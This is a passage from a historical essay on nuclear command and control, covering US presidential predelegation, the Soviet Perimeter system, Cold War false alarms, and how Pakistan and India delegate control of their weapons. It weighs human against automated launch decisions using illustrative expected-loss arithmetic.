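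The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* also told Strategic Air Command that a commander must not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and that it lasted only until he could reach the president or a successor. Retaliation had to be directed at the enemy identified as responsible. The Atlantic commander had to prepare every possible means of communication in advance. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* allowed him to "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after he had tried them all and established that communications were impossible.

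That is hard to reconcile with Eisenhower's demand for a commander who knew in fact that an attack had happened, because a severed cable or a radio failure also produces silence. The censors removed the passage just before this one, which may have contained further conditions. The same officer had to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets, which gave him a way to correct some mistakes.

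Much of the text of these instructions is still secret. In the State Department's edition, censors withheld three whole pages of the instructions to Strategic Air Command, six of those to the Atlantic commander and four of those to the European commander, including nearly all the operational limits. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* omits even the subject line. In 2001 the government released much of the master document on which all three sets of instructions were based, but the Defense Department apparently objected to releasing the rest because parts of it related to war plans still in effect. The missing passages include details of who else could know about the instructions.

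### Furtherance

Kennedy learned of these arrangements on 19 January 1961, the day before he took office. General Andrew Goodpaster, Eisenhower's staff secretary, showed him the book of advance authorisations in the president's emergency satchel and explained that they were meant to ensure the country "could not be caught by surprise" (Burr, 2020, *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*). Within two weeks, Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises. In January 1963 his Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, told colleagues that predelegation was not in the American interest, because a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. The National Security Archive's *First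 Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports both this objection and McNamara's recommendation, fourteen months later, that Johnson approve the updated version.

By then the instructions had the code name Furtherance. On 14 October 1968 Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, asked Johnson to change them in three ways, listed in the National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting*. Clifford said the existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States was attacked. The new orders would allow a limited response against either country alone, since the attack might be small or accidental. They would also answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons instead of nuclear ones. The third change was to issue two documents instead of one, with a separate guide to American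 nuclear agreements with other governments. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, said of the old plan, "This was dangerous." The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

Clifford's description does not fit the earlier papers well. The 1959 instructions limited retaliation to the enemy responsible, and Bundy's 1964 summary mentioned an attack on the Soviet Union but not on China. Perhaps the orders changed, or perhaps they told commanders to carry out a war plan that put both countries on one target list. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, leans towards a version of the second explanation. The first joint nuclear war plan, drawn up in 1960, covered China even if China had done nothing. A later version let the president spare individual countries, but the 1964 instructions apparently did not tell commanders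 to do so if he was dead. Burr cannot say why the correction came only in the last months of Johnson's presidency, or what a "limited response" would have involved. The 1964 text is still almost entirely blacked out.

The old response that Burr calls "automatic" relied on officers to follow their orders, not on machines to fire weapons. American planners at NATO's European headquarters used the word in the same way when they gave first priority to an "immediate, automatic" attack on eleven enemy headquarters, five of them assigned to the Navy's Sixth Fleet. Clifford and Rostow wanted senior officers to have more choice because they feared the officers would follow a bad order exactly.

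Nobody outside the government knows whether advance permission still exists. Feaver and Geers cite a report that the United States planned to revoke some or all of it in 1976, but the nuclear scholar Bruce Blair found that it continued into the late 1980s. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reported that when the first papers came out in 1998, the White House declined to comment and other sources said parts of the advance permission remained.

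### A trilemma with no machine in it

Feaver and Geers explain predelegation as a compromise within their trilemma of always, never and civilian control, and compare it with other ways of handling a president's death. Legal succession keeps civilians in charge, but it is slow, and few of the people in line would know the war plans. Passing command down through the Secretary of Defense to the next-ranking officers would be faster, but it would soon diverge from the legal line of succession, and if communications were intermittent, several people might each believe they were in command. Building networks to survive every conceivable attack would be ruinously expensive. Predelegation costs almost nothing, keeps the officer's action lawful because the president has already ordered it, and ends when the president is back in contact.

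The weakness of predelegation is that it leaves no lock to stop the officer from using the weapons. Feaver and Geers add that he must also be able to make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone below him. Preventing unauthorised use then depends on his integrity. They write that predelegation appears to strengthen civilian control but also sacrifices some of that control. Both can be true because the president sets the conditions for use beforehand but cannot enforce them when the officer acts.

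General Curtis LeMay, who led Strategic Air Command, gave grounds for the worry in 1957, when he told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. That would have been a first strike based on a general's reading of the intelligence, well outside anything Eisenhower approved. According to Burr, Eisenhower still had great confidence that his commanders would follow their instructions.

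### Cyber defence

Feaver and Geers think that attacks on computer networks put similar pressure on leaders. Malicious code moves too fast for consultation, it often exploits flaws only the attacker knows about, and few politicians understand the technology well enough to direct a response. But they also see two large differences. A ballistic missile has "a return address", while a hacker can route an attack through innocent machines in several countries. And even a severe cyber attack would probably do far less damage than a nuclear war, so leaders have less reason to accept the risks of giving permission in advance.

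The comparison works best for the air defence authority of 1956. In both cases the president may be alive and reachable, but the attack will be over before anyone can brief him. It works less well for retaliation, because Eisenhower was concerned about a president who was dead or cut off, whereas a country whose networks are under attack usually still has a government. Speed is also a less decisive reason for advance permission than it sounds. Feaver and Geers observe that a cyber operation usually takes many human steps to prepare, and that defenders can spot it at several of them. Taking over the servers that control a network of hijacked computers can require court orders, which leaves time to ask permission.

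They accept machines much more readily here than in nuclear command. Because attacks are so fast, they expect some automation of defence to be inevitable, and suggest that leaders should find it easy to authorise as long as the action is defensive. The inequality in the first section shows why. In an invented example, people are too slow to stop 95 percent of attacks and a machine misses 5 percent. The loss from missed attacks is A = 100, and the loss from blocking harmless traffic is N = 50. The machine reduces the expected loss from missed attacks by 0.9 × 100 = 90, and its false alarms cannot add more than 50 even if it blocks every harmless message. If the machine also strikes back at foreign computers, some of which might run a hospital, and N rises to 1,000, it is the better choice only if its rate of wrongful action exceeds the human rate by less than 9 percentage points. Leaders who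 distrust such a system can therefore let it block traffic but refuse to let it counterattack.

### Why officers and not machines

To prepare for the possible loss of the president, Eisenhower and his successors gave generals and admirals advance authority to use nuclear weapons. The released papers contain no proposal for an automatic device and no argument against one. Eisenhower feared false reports, small incidents that grew, and commanders who read their instructions too broadly. His worry about the Welles broadcast comes closest to a fear about machines, since anything that can fool an officer might also fool a sensor, but his remedy was better authentication. Feaver and Geers write that one of the main fears about predelegation was an automatic response. Like Rostow's complaint, that is a fear of rigid reactions, not a fear that the system might serve somebody else.

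The limits of technology partly explain why Eisenhower gave this permission to commanders rather than machines. He told his advisers that the possible conditions were infinitely varied, and no machine of 1959 could have judged whether two torpedoes meant an incident or a war. Retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States was a narrower problem. It depended on whether bombs had exploded on American soil, who had sent them, and whether anyone in authority was still alive. Instruments could have detected some of this, and the Soviet Union later built a system that relied on such signals. So the lack of an adequate machine does not fully explain why the American papers never mention one.

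A simpler explanation is that giving officers advance permission had already solved most of the problem. In the first section's example, the expected loss was 35 with people waiting for orders and 25 with the machine. Suppose permission cuts the officers' chance of failing to act from 0.3 to 0.1, because they no longer need orders from a president who may be dead, but doubles their chance of acting wrongly to 0.01. Their expected loss falls to 10 + 10 = 20. The machine is now the worse choice, even though people trust it as much as before, and it stays worse until the officers' chance of acting wrongly passes 0.015. A president who trusted his commanders as much as Eisenhower did had little reason to look for a machine to replace them.

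On this record, distrust of machines was not why people kept making the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is harder to say whether anyone in Washington considered automating that decision and rejected the idea. Burr notes that predelegation could not be discussed even in top secret studies of weaknesses in command and communications, so a study of automatic retaliation could be missing from the files that historians have seen.

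## The Soviet Perimeter system and the decision to keep a person in it

Soviet officials considered a machine that would order nuclear retaliation by itself, but Perimeter, the system they put on duty in 1985, was slightly less automatic. It can detect nuclear explosions, check whether the high command is still in contact, and relay launch orders to missiles across the country. On the best evidence, however, it cannot order a launch without a decision by officers in a bunker. Some writers call Perimeter "Dead Hand", while others use that name only for the fully automatic version, which causes much of the confusion about both.

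### The problem Perimeter answered

In the second half of the 1960s, a high-level commission studied how the Soviet Union should use its growing missile force. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) recounts that the government rejected launching on warning and chose to absorb a first strike, then retaliate with whatever survived. It had no radars close to the United States, so a warning would have left its leaders very little time. American missiles of the 1970s were also not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos. The plan would work only if someone survived to give the order and the order reached the missile forces.

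Soviet specialists doubted that the country could launch much of its missile force after a full-scale attack. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995) collects interviews with former Soviet officers and officials, including the missile tester Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had calculated that only 2 percent of the missiles could be launched. The rocket forces' institute estimated 10 percent. A single military cable connected Moscow with the Far East.

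The leaders were also a weak point. Igor Illarionov, a defence ministry aide, recalled that neither Nikita Khrushchev nor Leonid Brezhnev wanted personal responsibility for a launch decision, and that gathering the top officials to share that responsibility would take hours. At an exercise in 1972, officers handed Brezhnev a button and asked him to authorise a retaliatory strike. General Andrian Danilevich, who was there, said that Brezhnev turned pale, his hand shook, and he kept asking whether this was definitely an exercise.

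The time available to respond to an attack shrank in December 1983, when the United States installed accurate Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Soviet planners then expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first impact, according to the *Wired* article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009).

Danilevich told Hines that the General Staff had dealt with negative control first, by making sure that nobody could launch a weapon without authority. It then turned to what he called the opposite question, how to guarantee that the weapons would be launched. Podvig reports that one of the designers' criteria was that an unauthorised launch should be about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

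### From the alarm to the launch

In peacetime, Soviet strategic forces could not physically carry out even a genuine launch order until the leadership sent a preliminary command, which opened the channels for launch orders. After an alarm, the duty officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call, probably with the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would send the preliminary command from portable terminals. Podvig thinks they could have done so without overwhelming evidence of an attack, because the command did not launch anything. The command also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch later, under set conditions.

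The first condition is a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. Sensors detect the flash, the ground shock, the radiation and the change in air pressure.

The second is the loss of the leadership. In Thompson's description, the system tests its links to the General Staff. If they still work and 15 minutes to an hour passes with no further sign of attack, it shuts down, on the assumption that somebody with authority is still alive. If the links are dead, the power to launch passes to whoever is on duty in the bunker, who might be a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer.

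*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993), a newspaper article by a former Minuteman officer, made the rest of the chain public. A buried antenna sends the launch order to command rockets as far as 600 miles away. These rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the codes by radio. The missiles below then fire without any action by their own crews.

The Soviet Union rehearsed the sequence on 13 November 1984. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff activated a radio station near Moscow, which ordered a command rocket to launch from a test site at Kapustin Yar. The rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in Kazakhstan, which took off towards the Kamchatka peninsula. American intelligence tracked the two launches, which were 40 minutes apart and looked like an ordinary test at the time.

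### Disagreement over the last step

Hines heard four incompatible stories about what happens once the sensors have registered an attack and the leaders are silent. He spoke to Danilevich and General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had overseen control systems for the Strategic Rocket Forces. He also spoke to Vitalii Kataev, an arms adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee, and Viktor Surikov, deputy director of the country's leading missile research institute, who said he had helped design the automatic trigger.

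The best-known later accounts draw heavily on Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on Perimeter in 1984, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Yarynich was Thompson's main source. According to a 2012 obituary in West Hawaii Today by David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a book on the Cold War arms race, Yarynich had also given Blair key details in the early 1990s. Blair had other sources too, including Russians who had designed and operated the system and American officials who corroborated parts of what the Russians told him.

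| Who | What sends the launch order once the system is on |
| --- | --- |
| Korobushin, 1992 | Sensors, with no need for anyone to push a button |
| Kataev, 1993 | Automatic triggers attached to each command rocket |
| Danilevich, 1992 | People, because the General Staff rejected the automatic version |
| Surikov, 1993 | Not the automatic trigger, which was designed but never built |
| Blair, 1993 | An automated apparatus, with a small team for "certain mechanical procedures" |
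| Yarynich, 2009 | Officers in the bunker, who may decide not to |
| Hoffman, 2012 | A "partially automatic" system with a handful of duty officers |
| Podvig, 2025 | Someone in the chain of command, with an unknown degree of freedom |

Blair and Yarynich may be describing the same people. An officer assigned to carry out a mechanical procedure can refuse, so Blair's small team could have had a veto even if nobody intended to give them one. Most of what Blair calls automatic also happens after the team has carried out its procedure, when rockets and missiles launch without their crews.

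The accounts of Korobushin and Kataev are harder to reconcile with the rest. Kataev was in the room when Korobushin gave his interview, so the two accounts are not independent. Surikov said that Korobushin himself had advised the high command against the automatic trigger. Danilevich was also inconsistent. He first described a rocket that launched itself when instruments detected a massive hit, then agreed with Hines that someone had to push a button, and later in the same conversation said that the idea of an automatic system had been dropped.

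In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received adequate attention. Podvig (2006) published the passage in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* and concluded that the Soviet Union never built such a system. Belyakov was well placed to know, and he would hardly have asked for a system that was already on duty. His complaint is strong evidence against Kataev's claim that the automatic trigger was working by the early 1980s, though it cannot rule out a later change.

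Perimeter probably still exists. Thompson's sources told him in 2009 that it did, and that engineers kept upgrading it. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?*, a post on a blog about Russian defence policy, reproduces a later Interfax report based on an interview with Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the rocket forces. The report's headline was that the system had been modernised. Neither account establishes what the officers in the bunker can now do.

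### The version the high command turned down

Yarynich told Thompson that before 1985 Soviet engineers designed several systems that could launch a counterattack with no human involvement, and that the high command rejected all of them. Surikov recalled that his institute's director and the party secretary for military industry approved his design, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev turned it down, evidently after becoming chief of the General Staff in September 1984. Both recollections fit with Belyakov's complaint in 1985, so the rejection is fairly well established.

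The reasons for the rejection are much less certain. Surikov gave none. Thompson's article reports none from Yarynich, though Yarynich clearly valued having a person there. When Thompson asked what would happen if an earthquake, a computer virus and a power cut together convinced the system that war had begun, Yarynich answered that there would still be at least one human hand to stop it. Hines had earlier asked Korobushin about an earthquake, and Korobushin answered instead that the system is off except in a crisis.

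Danilevich is therefore the only witness who explained the decision. He called an automatic system "very dangerous because it can cause accidental nuclear war with unpredictable consequences". He also said it had become unnecessary because early warning had improved enough for a group of leaders to confer, mobile missiles and submarines would survive an attack, and several separate command centres could send the launch order.

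Danilevich spoke in 1992, about eight years after the events. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) point out in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that even the analysts who worked on these interviews for the Pentagon recognised that time and selective memory distort such testimony. But Danilevich had spent 26 years on the General Staff, and another general told Hines that few people in the armed forces knew more about its strategy.

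### A device for calming leaders

According to Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, the system's main purpose was to restrain the Soviet leadership. A leader who believes he must retaliate within ten minutes or never may launch on a false alarm caused by a flock of geese. If he can switch on Perimeter instead, he can wait, because retaliation will follow even if he is killed. Zheleznyakov told Thompson that the point was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

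If this is right, the Soviet Union adopted a partly automatic system because it distrusted human judgment under pressure. That would also explain why Moscow kept Perimeter secret. Secrecy makes little sense for a weapon meant to frighten Washington, but a secret system could still reassure Soviet leaders.

The logic is sound, but there is little evidence that anyone had this purpose in mind at the time, only what two men told one journalist about 25 years later. In a 2009 radio interview carried by KPBS, the host Guy Raz asked Thompson how plausible the theory was, since the United States had publicised its own missile defence plans as a deterrent. Thompson replied that the Soviets thought about deterrence very differently. He also offered simpler explanations for the silence, including habitual secrecy and a fear that the Americans would find a way to disable or trick the system.

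Other evidence counts against the theory that Perimeter was built to make it easier for leaders to wait before launching. Belyakov wanted the automatic version switched on "with a notification to the adversary", which is ordinary deterrence. Korobushin said his main objective had been a control system that could launch as soon as it detected an American attack, and boasted that an order from Moscow could reach every launch site in 13 seconds. Waiting for explosions had also been the official plan for well over a decade before Perimeter went on duty. Perimeter probably did make waiting easier, but that may have been a welcome side effect that its builders later came to see as its purpose.

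### What people did during false alarms

The false alarms of the period suggest what an officer at the last step might contribute. The American ones are better documented. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs them from declassified papers.

NORAD, the North American air defence command, continuously sent other command posts a message giving the number of incoming missiles, partly to check that the circuits worked. In 1980 a faulty 47-cent chip began putting the digit 2 into that number. At 2:25 in the morning on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first reading, the duty controller ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD gave the all clear at 2:28, and the crews soon shut the engines down.

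The alarm should have ended there, but the displays kept showing numbers, including a report at the Pentagon of 220 missiles that had "already impacted". At 2:39 the Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of command posts, and a minute later NORAD assessed the information as false. Although everyone on the call was reportedly convinced that the data were wrong, the duty officer raised the conference to the next level of seriousness ten minutes in, and a flying command post took off in the Pacific. The conference ended at 2:57.

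Three days later, the fault reappeared after engineers had put the computers back in the same configuration to try to reproduce it. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their bombers again and stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the other command posts had agreed there was no attack.

Nobody came close to launching a missile. But Podvig sees no good reason why it took so long to end the alarms, and concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The officers followed checklists, none of which covered a display that had stopped making sense. They could tell the alarms were false because they had a second source of information, direct data from satellites and radars, which showed nothing.

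On 26 September 1983, a computer at the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites reported one American missile launch and then several more. The officer in charge, Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment, which seemed to be working, and the satellite's pictures, which showed no launch. He knew that the satellite system was new and had given false alarms before, and he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with a handful of missiles. He reported the alarm as false, and investigators later blamed software that had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

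Podvig thinks that crediting Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, as people often do, exaggerates the danger. The alarm had apparently already travelled automatically to the General Staff, where such alarms arrived fairly regularly, and officers there would probably have recognised it as false without him. Even if they had believed it, they would at most have sent the preliminary command and waited for explosions. This procedure was a large part of the protection, and it would have protected an automatic system as well, because a machine that waits for nuclear explosions would not have launched on a false alarm caused by sunlight on clouds or a faulty chip in Colorado.

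People could also cause false alarms. In January 1978, the commander of a radar unit in the Soviet Far East ran a training program on the live computer to impress a visiting party official. The radar sent a warning of a Chinese missile attack to every higher command centre, and officers cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

An incident from the mid-1970s comes closer to the position of Perimeter's officers. A technical fault sent the Strategic Rocket Forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Staff at only one of about thirty command centres obeyed, while those at the others decided the order was a mistake. Their refusal was good for negative control, but a general worried about positive control might have wondered how many of them would have obeyed a real order.

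In the first section's invented example, the machine acted wrongly with probability 0.02, for an expected loss of 20, and failed to act when it should have with probability 0.05. Suppose an officer now has to approve every launch and refuses one valid order in ten. His refusals add 0.1 × 0.95 × 100 = 9.5 to the expected loss, so he lowers the total only if he stops more than 9.5/20, or a little under half, of the false orders. If he refused one order in ten at random, he would increase the expected loss, because he would stop only a tenth of the false orders.

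Petrov had pictures to check, and the country around him was normal. An officer in Perimeter's bunker would see that sensors had reported nuclear explosions and that the lines to Moscow were dead, and he would have few other ways to check whether either was a mistake. Thompson suggested to Yarynich that any officer in that position would simply follow the checklist and launch. Yarynich said he did not know whether he would have pushed the button.

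### What the generals feared

Perimeter is the closest historical test of whether distrust of a machine can hold back automation. Engineers had a design that would let a machine give the order to fire, and the high command refused it. Neither the American coded locks nor presidents' advance permission involved a choice about whether a machine should give that order.

Danilevich, the only witness who gave a reason for the distrust, feared an accidental war, which suggests that the distrust was of malfunction. None of the witnesses suggested that an automatic system might serve somebody else. The fear of American interference that Thompson mentions is a fear of subversion, but it led the Soviet Union to hide the system, not to put people in it. Two American senators, Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, raised a similar concern in their report to the Senate on the June 1980 alarms. They worried that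 an enemy might feed stray data into the warning network to confuse its operators. After the chip failure, NORAD changed the format of its message, and its operators kept using the displays.

Soviet designers put more effort into guarding against disloyal people than against a disloyal machine. Perimeter constrained the officers in the bunker at least as much as they constrained it, since they could do nothing until the leadership had sent its command, the sensors had registered explosions and the links to Moscow had failed.

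Reluctance to take responsibility does not explain why Perimeter included officers either. Yarynich praised the system because "we remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military". But a leader who wants to avoid the decision to launch has a reason to prefer a fully automatic system, which would spare everyone from making it. With Perimeter, a junior officer could still have to make that decision.

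There are two possible explanations besides the fear of accidents. Danilevich said that other ways of guaranteeing retaliation had made the automatic trigger unnecessary. Institutional rivalry may also explain the decision. The trigger's known supporters worked in the missile industry or were party officials who oversaw it, while Akhromeev, who refused it, was a soldier. Hines found that the industry regularly pressed the armed forces to take weapons they had not asked for, and Akhromeev may have seen the trigger as another of these.

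The case partly meets the tests set out in the first section. The state declined to automate a step it could have automated, and a senior officer said the danger of a mistake was one reason. But he said this years later, and the only document from the time records that the idea was neglected and gives no reason. It is reasonable to conclude that fear of malfunction helped keep people in Perimeter, but there is no evidence that fear of a disloyal machine did.

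## Coup risk and attack risk in Pakistan, India and North Korea

Pakistan's army has taken over the government four times since independence in 1947. The country's nuclear weapons are mainly meant to deter an attack by India, whose armed forces are far stronger. Pakistan's leaders therefore have good reason to keep control of the weapons from their own officers, but also to give officers that control before an Indian attack cuts communications. One might expect leaders with both fears to want an automated launch system, which could retaliate even if they had been killed and would not try to overthrow them.

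India and North Korea both fear coups and attacks, but in different proportions. The most detailed comparison of such states is Arceneaux's *Beyond the Rubicon* (2019), which draws on interviews with retired officers and officials from India, Pakistan and South Africa.

### When commanders can fire

Like Narang, Arceneaux sorts states by when they give lower commanders the ability to fire. Delegative states give commanders working weapons in peacetime, conditional states do so early in a crisis, and assertive states wait until late in one. He ignores whether commanders have permission to fire, because an officer with a working weapon can use it without permission.

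To classify a state, he looks at three kinds of control. Administrative controls determine who may order a launch. Physical controls concern whether the parts of a weapon are assembled and mounted on a missile or aircraft and, if not, how far apart they are kept. Technical controls are locks, such as permissive action links.

| | Delegative | Conditional | Assertive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commanders can fire | In peacetime | Early in a crisis | Late in a crisis |
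| Administrative controls | Spread among commanders | Central in peacetime, spread in a crisis | Central |
| Physical controls | Weapons assembled and mounted | Parts kept close together | Parts kept apart and scattered |
| Technical controls | Few or none | Locks that crews can bypass | Extensive locks |
| Main danger | Accident or unauthorised use | Unintended escalation | Decapitation |

The invented figures used earlier show why a state might change its arrangements when a crisis starts. Advance permission cut the officers' chance of failing to fire when they should from 0.3 to 0.1, and raised their chance of firing wrongly from 0.005 to 0.01. If wrongful firing causes a loss of 1,000, the permission adds 0.005 × 1,000 = 5 to the expected loss. It also reduces the expected loss by 0.2 × A, where A is the loss from failing to act multiplied by the chance that action is needed. If A is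 100 in a crisis, the reduction is 20 and the permission is worth giving. In peacetime an attack might be a twentieth as likely, so A is 5, the reduction is only 1, and the weapons should stay in storage. A ruler who distrusts his officers more, and thinks permission would raise the chance of wrongful firing by 0.025, would expect it to add a loss of 25 and would refuse it even in the crisis.

The example leaves out the enemy's reaction. A state that mounts its warheads as a precaution looks to its enemy much like a state about to attack. It also mounts them when its leaders are least sure what is happening.

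### Neighbours, rivals and officers

Arceneaux argues that a state bordering an enemy able to overrun it with conventional forces has to make its threat of early nuclear use believable, so it gives commanders the weapons in peacetime. If its rulers also fear a coup, they wait until a crisis begins to hand over the weapons. Rulers who are in danger only from a coup keep tight control even in a crisis.

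Where neither danger exists, whether the armed forces get the weapons depends on their relations with the country's rulers. They get them if they run their own affairs, but not if civilians supervise them closely. He judges a force's independence by who approves senior promotions, who decides on weapons and doctrine, and whether officers sit on the bodies that make defence policy.

Feaver's simpler rule is that governments give more control of nuclear weapons to obedient armed forces and less to ones that might stage a coup. The rule failed in all three countries Arceneaux studied in detail. Pakistan has had coups, yet it gives its military control early in a crisis, while India and apartheid South Africa gave almost none to their obedient forces.

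South Africa is the more striking exception, because President P. W. Botha trusted his generals and relied on them to maintain white minority rule. Even so, his government rejected their request in the late 1980s for more advanced weapons, including warheads small enough for long-range missiles. According to Narang, South Africa kept its bombs in pieces, and assembling one required political, military and scientific representatives.

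The evidence for the new theory is limited, even though it covers seven countries. Arceneaux chose India, Pakistan and South Africa to test different parts of the theory, so each part has only one detailed case. He then checked Britain, France, China and Israel briefly. He reported seven correct predictions out of eight, apparently counting France twice, before and after the end of the Cold War. The incorrect prediction was for Israel. He left out North Korea for lack of data.

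The best rival explanation is that states choose a nuclear strategy first and then build the command system that strategy requires. A state that plans to fire first must give its military control of the weapons early, while one that plans only to retaliate can wait. This explanation fits India and South Africa. It also explains why Pakistan delegates control early in a crisis, but not why it avoids delegating in peacetime. Arceneaux accepts that the two explanations are probably complementary.

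A more basic difficulty is that command systems are secret. Narang writes that analysts have often inferred them from a state's strategy, and calls himself the guiltiest of all. If an analyst infers from a state's strategy that it hands over its weapons early, the match between strategy and command is not evidence of anything, because the analyst assumed it.

### Pakistan

Pakistan's prime minister chairs the National Command Authority, which has overseen the country's nuclear weapons since 2000. In practice the army controls the weapons through the Strategic Plans Division, which prepares the authority's meetings, drafts its policies and plans how the forces would move and fire. Civilians began the programme in 1972 and gradually lost control of it. When Benazir Bhutto became prime minister in 1988, she had to promise not to alter nuclear policy. In 1993 the army chief forced the president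 and prime minister to resign, and the president left the nuclear papers to the army.

Pakistan's army, the institution most able to stage a coup, already has the nuclear weapons, and central control protects its hold on them from civilian rivals. Pakistan's controls therefore do not show a civilian government protecting itself from soldiers. The army also has to guard against insiders. After the scientist A. Q. Khan was found to have passed nuclear technology to Iran and others, the Strategic Plans Division set up a security branch and a screening programme. Every two years, the division checks the associates, politics, finances and health of everyone who works with the weapons.

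By most accounts, Pakistan in peacetime stores its warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them, and separates the nuclear cores from the detonators. Some analysts doubt that it takes the warheads apart. The distances are probably short, estimated at ten kilometres at most, and some sites may hold all the parts. Khalid Kidwai, who ran the Strategic Plans Division from 2000 to 2013, has said that crews could put weapons together "very quickly" and that the locks take a twelve-digit code. It is unclear whether he meant one lock or several with shorter codes.

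The twelve-digit locks would stop a thief or a lone officer in peacetime, but not a unit whose commanders agreed to fire. Mahmud Durrani, a retired general, wrote in 2004 that bases hold the codes and that the army probably splits each code between two commanders. Technical teams at the bases can probably bypass the locks. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who worked in the division, has written that the units holding the weapons must be "capable of launch even if orders from the [National Command Authority] are not received".

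Pakistan leaves the units this freedom mainly because India's conventional forces are stronger. From 1998 India spent an average of about $44 billion a year on its armed forces, against about $8 billion for Pakistan. Khan expected Indian forces to break through within one or two weeks of fighting. Other scholars doubt this, because the terrain is rough, Pakistan's forces are well placed, and India's army, navy and air force cooperate poorly. But Pakistan's commanders plan for the threat they perceive. Kidwai said in 2002 that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons if India took a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy or destabilised it from within.

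The Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile that Pakistan deployed by 2013, makes the handover harder to time. It flies only 60 to 70 kilometres, so it cannot reach India's major cities and is useful mainly against Indian troops who have crossed the border. Its launchers have to move close to the fighting, where the enemy can destroy them or jam their radios. If the crew already has everything it needs to fire, an officer about to lose his launcher to Indian tanks can fire on his own judgement. If headquarters waits, its order may never arrive. Indian commanders who saw Nasr launchers moving forward would also have strong reason to destroy them at once.

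Some of this is better established than the rest. The Nasr exists, and Kidwai made his statements in public. Accounts of the storage and the codes come largely from retired insiders, who have an interest in convincing Washington that the weapons are safe and Delhi that they are ready. The early handover is an inference from these accounts and from Pakistan's strategy. Narang calls it a hypothesis, and nobody outside the country has published the orders a Nasr crew would receive.

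### India

Indian politicians distrusted soldiers from the start. Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, saw the army as an instrument of British rule, and civilian leaders abolished the post of commander-in-chief soon after independence. In 1958 they saw the military take power in Pakistan for the first time.

When India began to stockpile nuclear weapons in the late 1980s, it divided each one among several institutions. The Department of Atomic Energy kept the cores, a defence research agency kept the triggers and detonators, and the armed forces had only the aircraft and missiles. Before a strike, the department would pass the cores to the research agency, which would assemble the bombs and deliver them to the air force. Gaurav Kampani, a historian of the programme, found that the emergency procedure amounted to gathering everyone who knew about the weapons in one place. During a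 crisis with Pakistan in 1986, India's military leaders did not know whether they could deliver a nuclear weapon.

This distrust made India's weapons slower to prepare. Indian planners accepted a delay of up to 72 hours, and even later, getting much of the arsenal ready could take several hours or a whole day. India could tolerate the delay because it did not expect Pakistan or China to overrun it. Pakistan's forces were weaker, and mountains protected the border with China.

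Since 2003 a Nuclear Command Authority under the prime minister has controlled India's nuclear weapons, and a separate military command would carry out its orders. The prime minister's office must approve each step, including arming the weapons, dispersing them, mounting them and releasing them to the military. Arun Prakash, a former head of the navy, told Arceneaux that civilians had insisted on central control because they feared that access to the weapons would give the armed forces leverage over them.

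That testimony complicates the finding that Feaver's rule failed in India. Arceneaux counts India's civil-military relations as stable because the armed forces have never tried to seize power, but his own interviews include many civilians who feared they might. If the rule is about what leaders fear and not what officers have done, India fits it rather well. The fear has eased in at least one respect. It long kept India from appointing a single chief over all three services, but the first one took office in January 2020, after the dissertation appeared.

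Newer weapons make it harder to keep warheads and missiles separate. India now seals some missiles in canisters with the warhead already mounted, which protects the fuel, removes several steps before launch and lets crews fire from almost anywhere. A submarine has no room to store warheads separately. India's first missile submarine, the *Arihant*, completed a patrol in 2018, though it is unclear whether it carried nuclear weapons. Christopher Clary and Narang have argued that Indian control is loosening as a result, and Narang lists India as a state that might now hand over its weapons early in a crisis.

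Arceneaux disagrees, citing retired officials who told him in interviews that civilians would keep control and that better locks, procedures and radio links would replace physical separation. Indian weapons already seem to need a code at the last stage before use, although almost nothing about the locks is public. The officials had helped to run the system, so they were unlikely to call its controls loose. Their plan also faces the US Navy's old objection to coded locks on submarines, that a lost message would disable the weapons. If India goes ahead anyway, a mechanism will replace the check that civilian scientists used to provide by keeping the weapons' cores in their own stores.

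### North Korea's automatic strike

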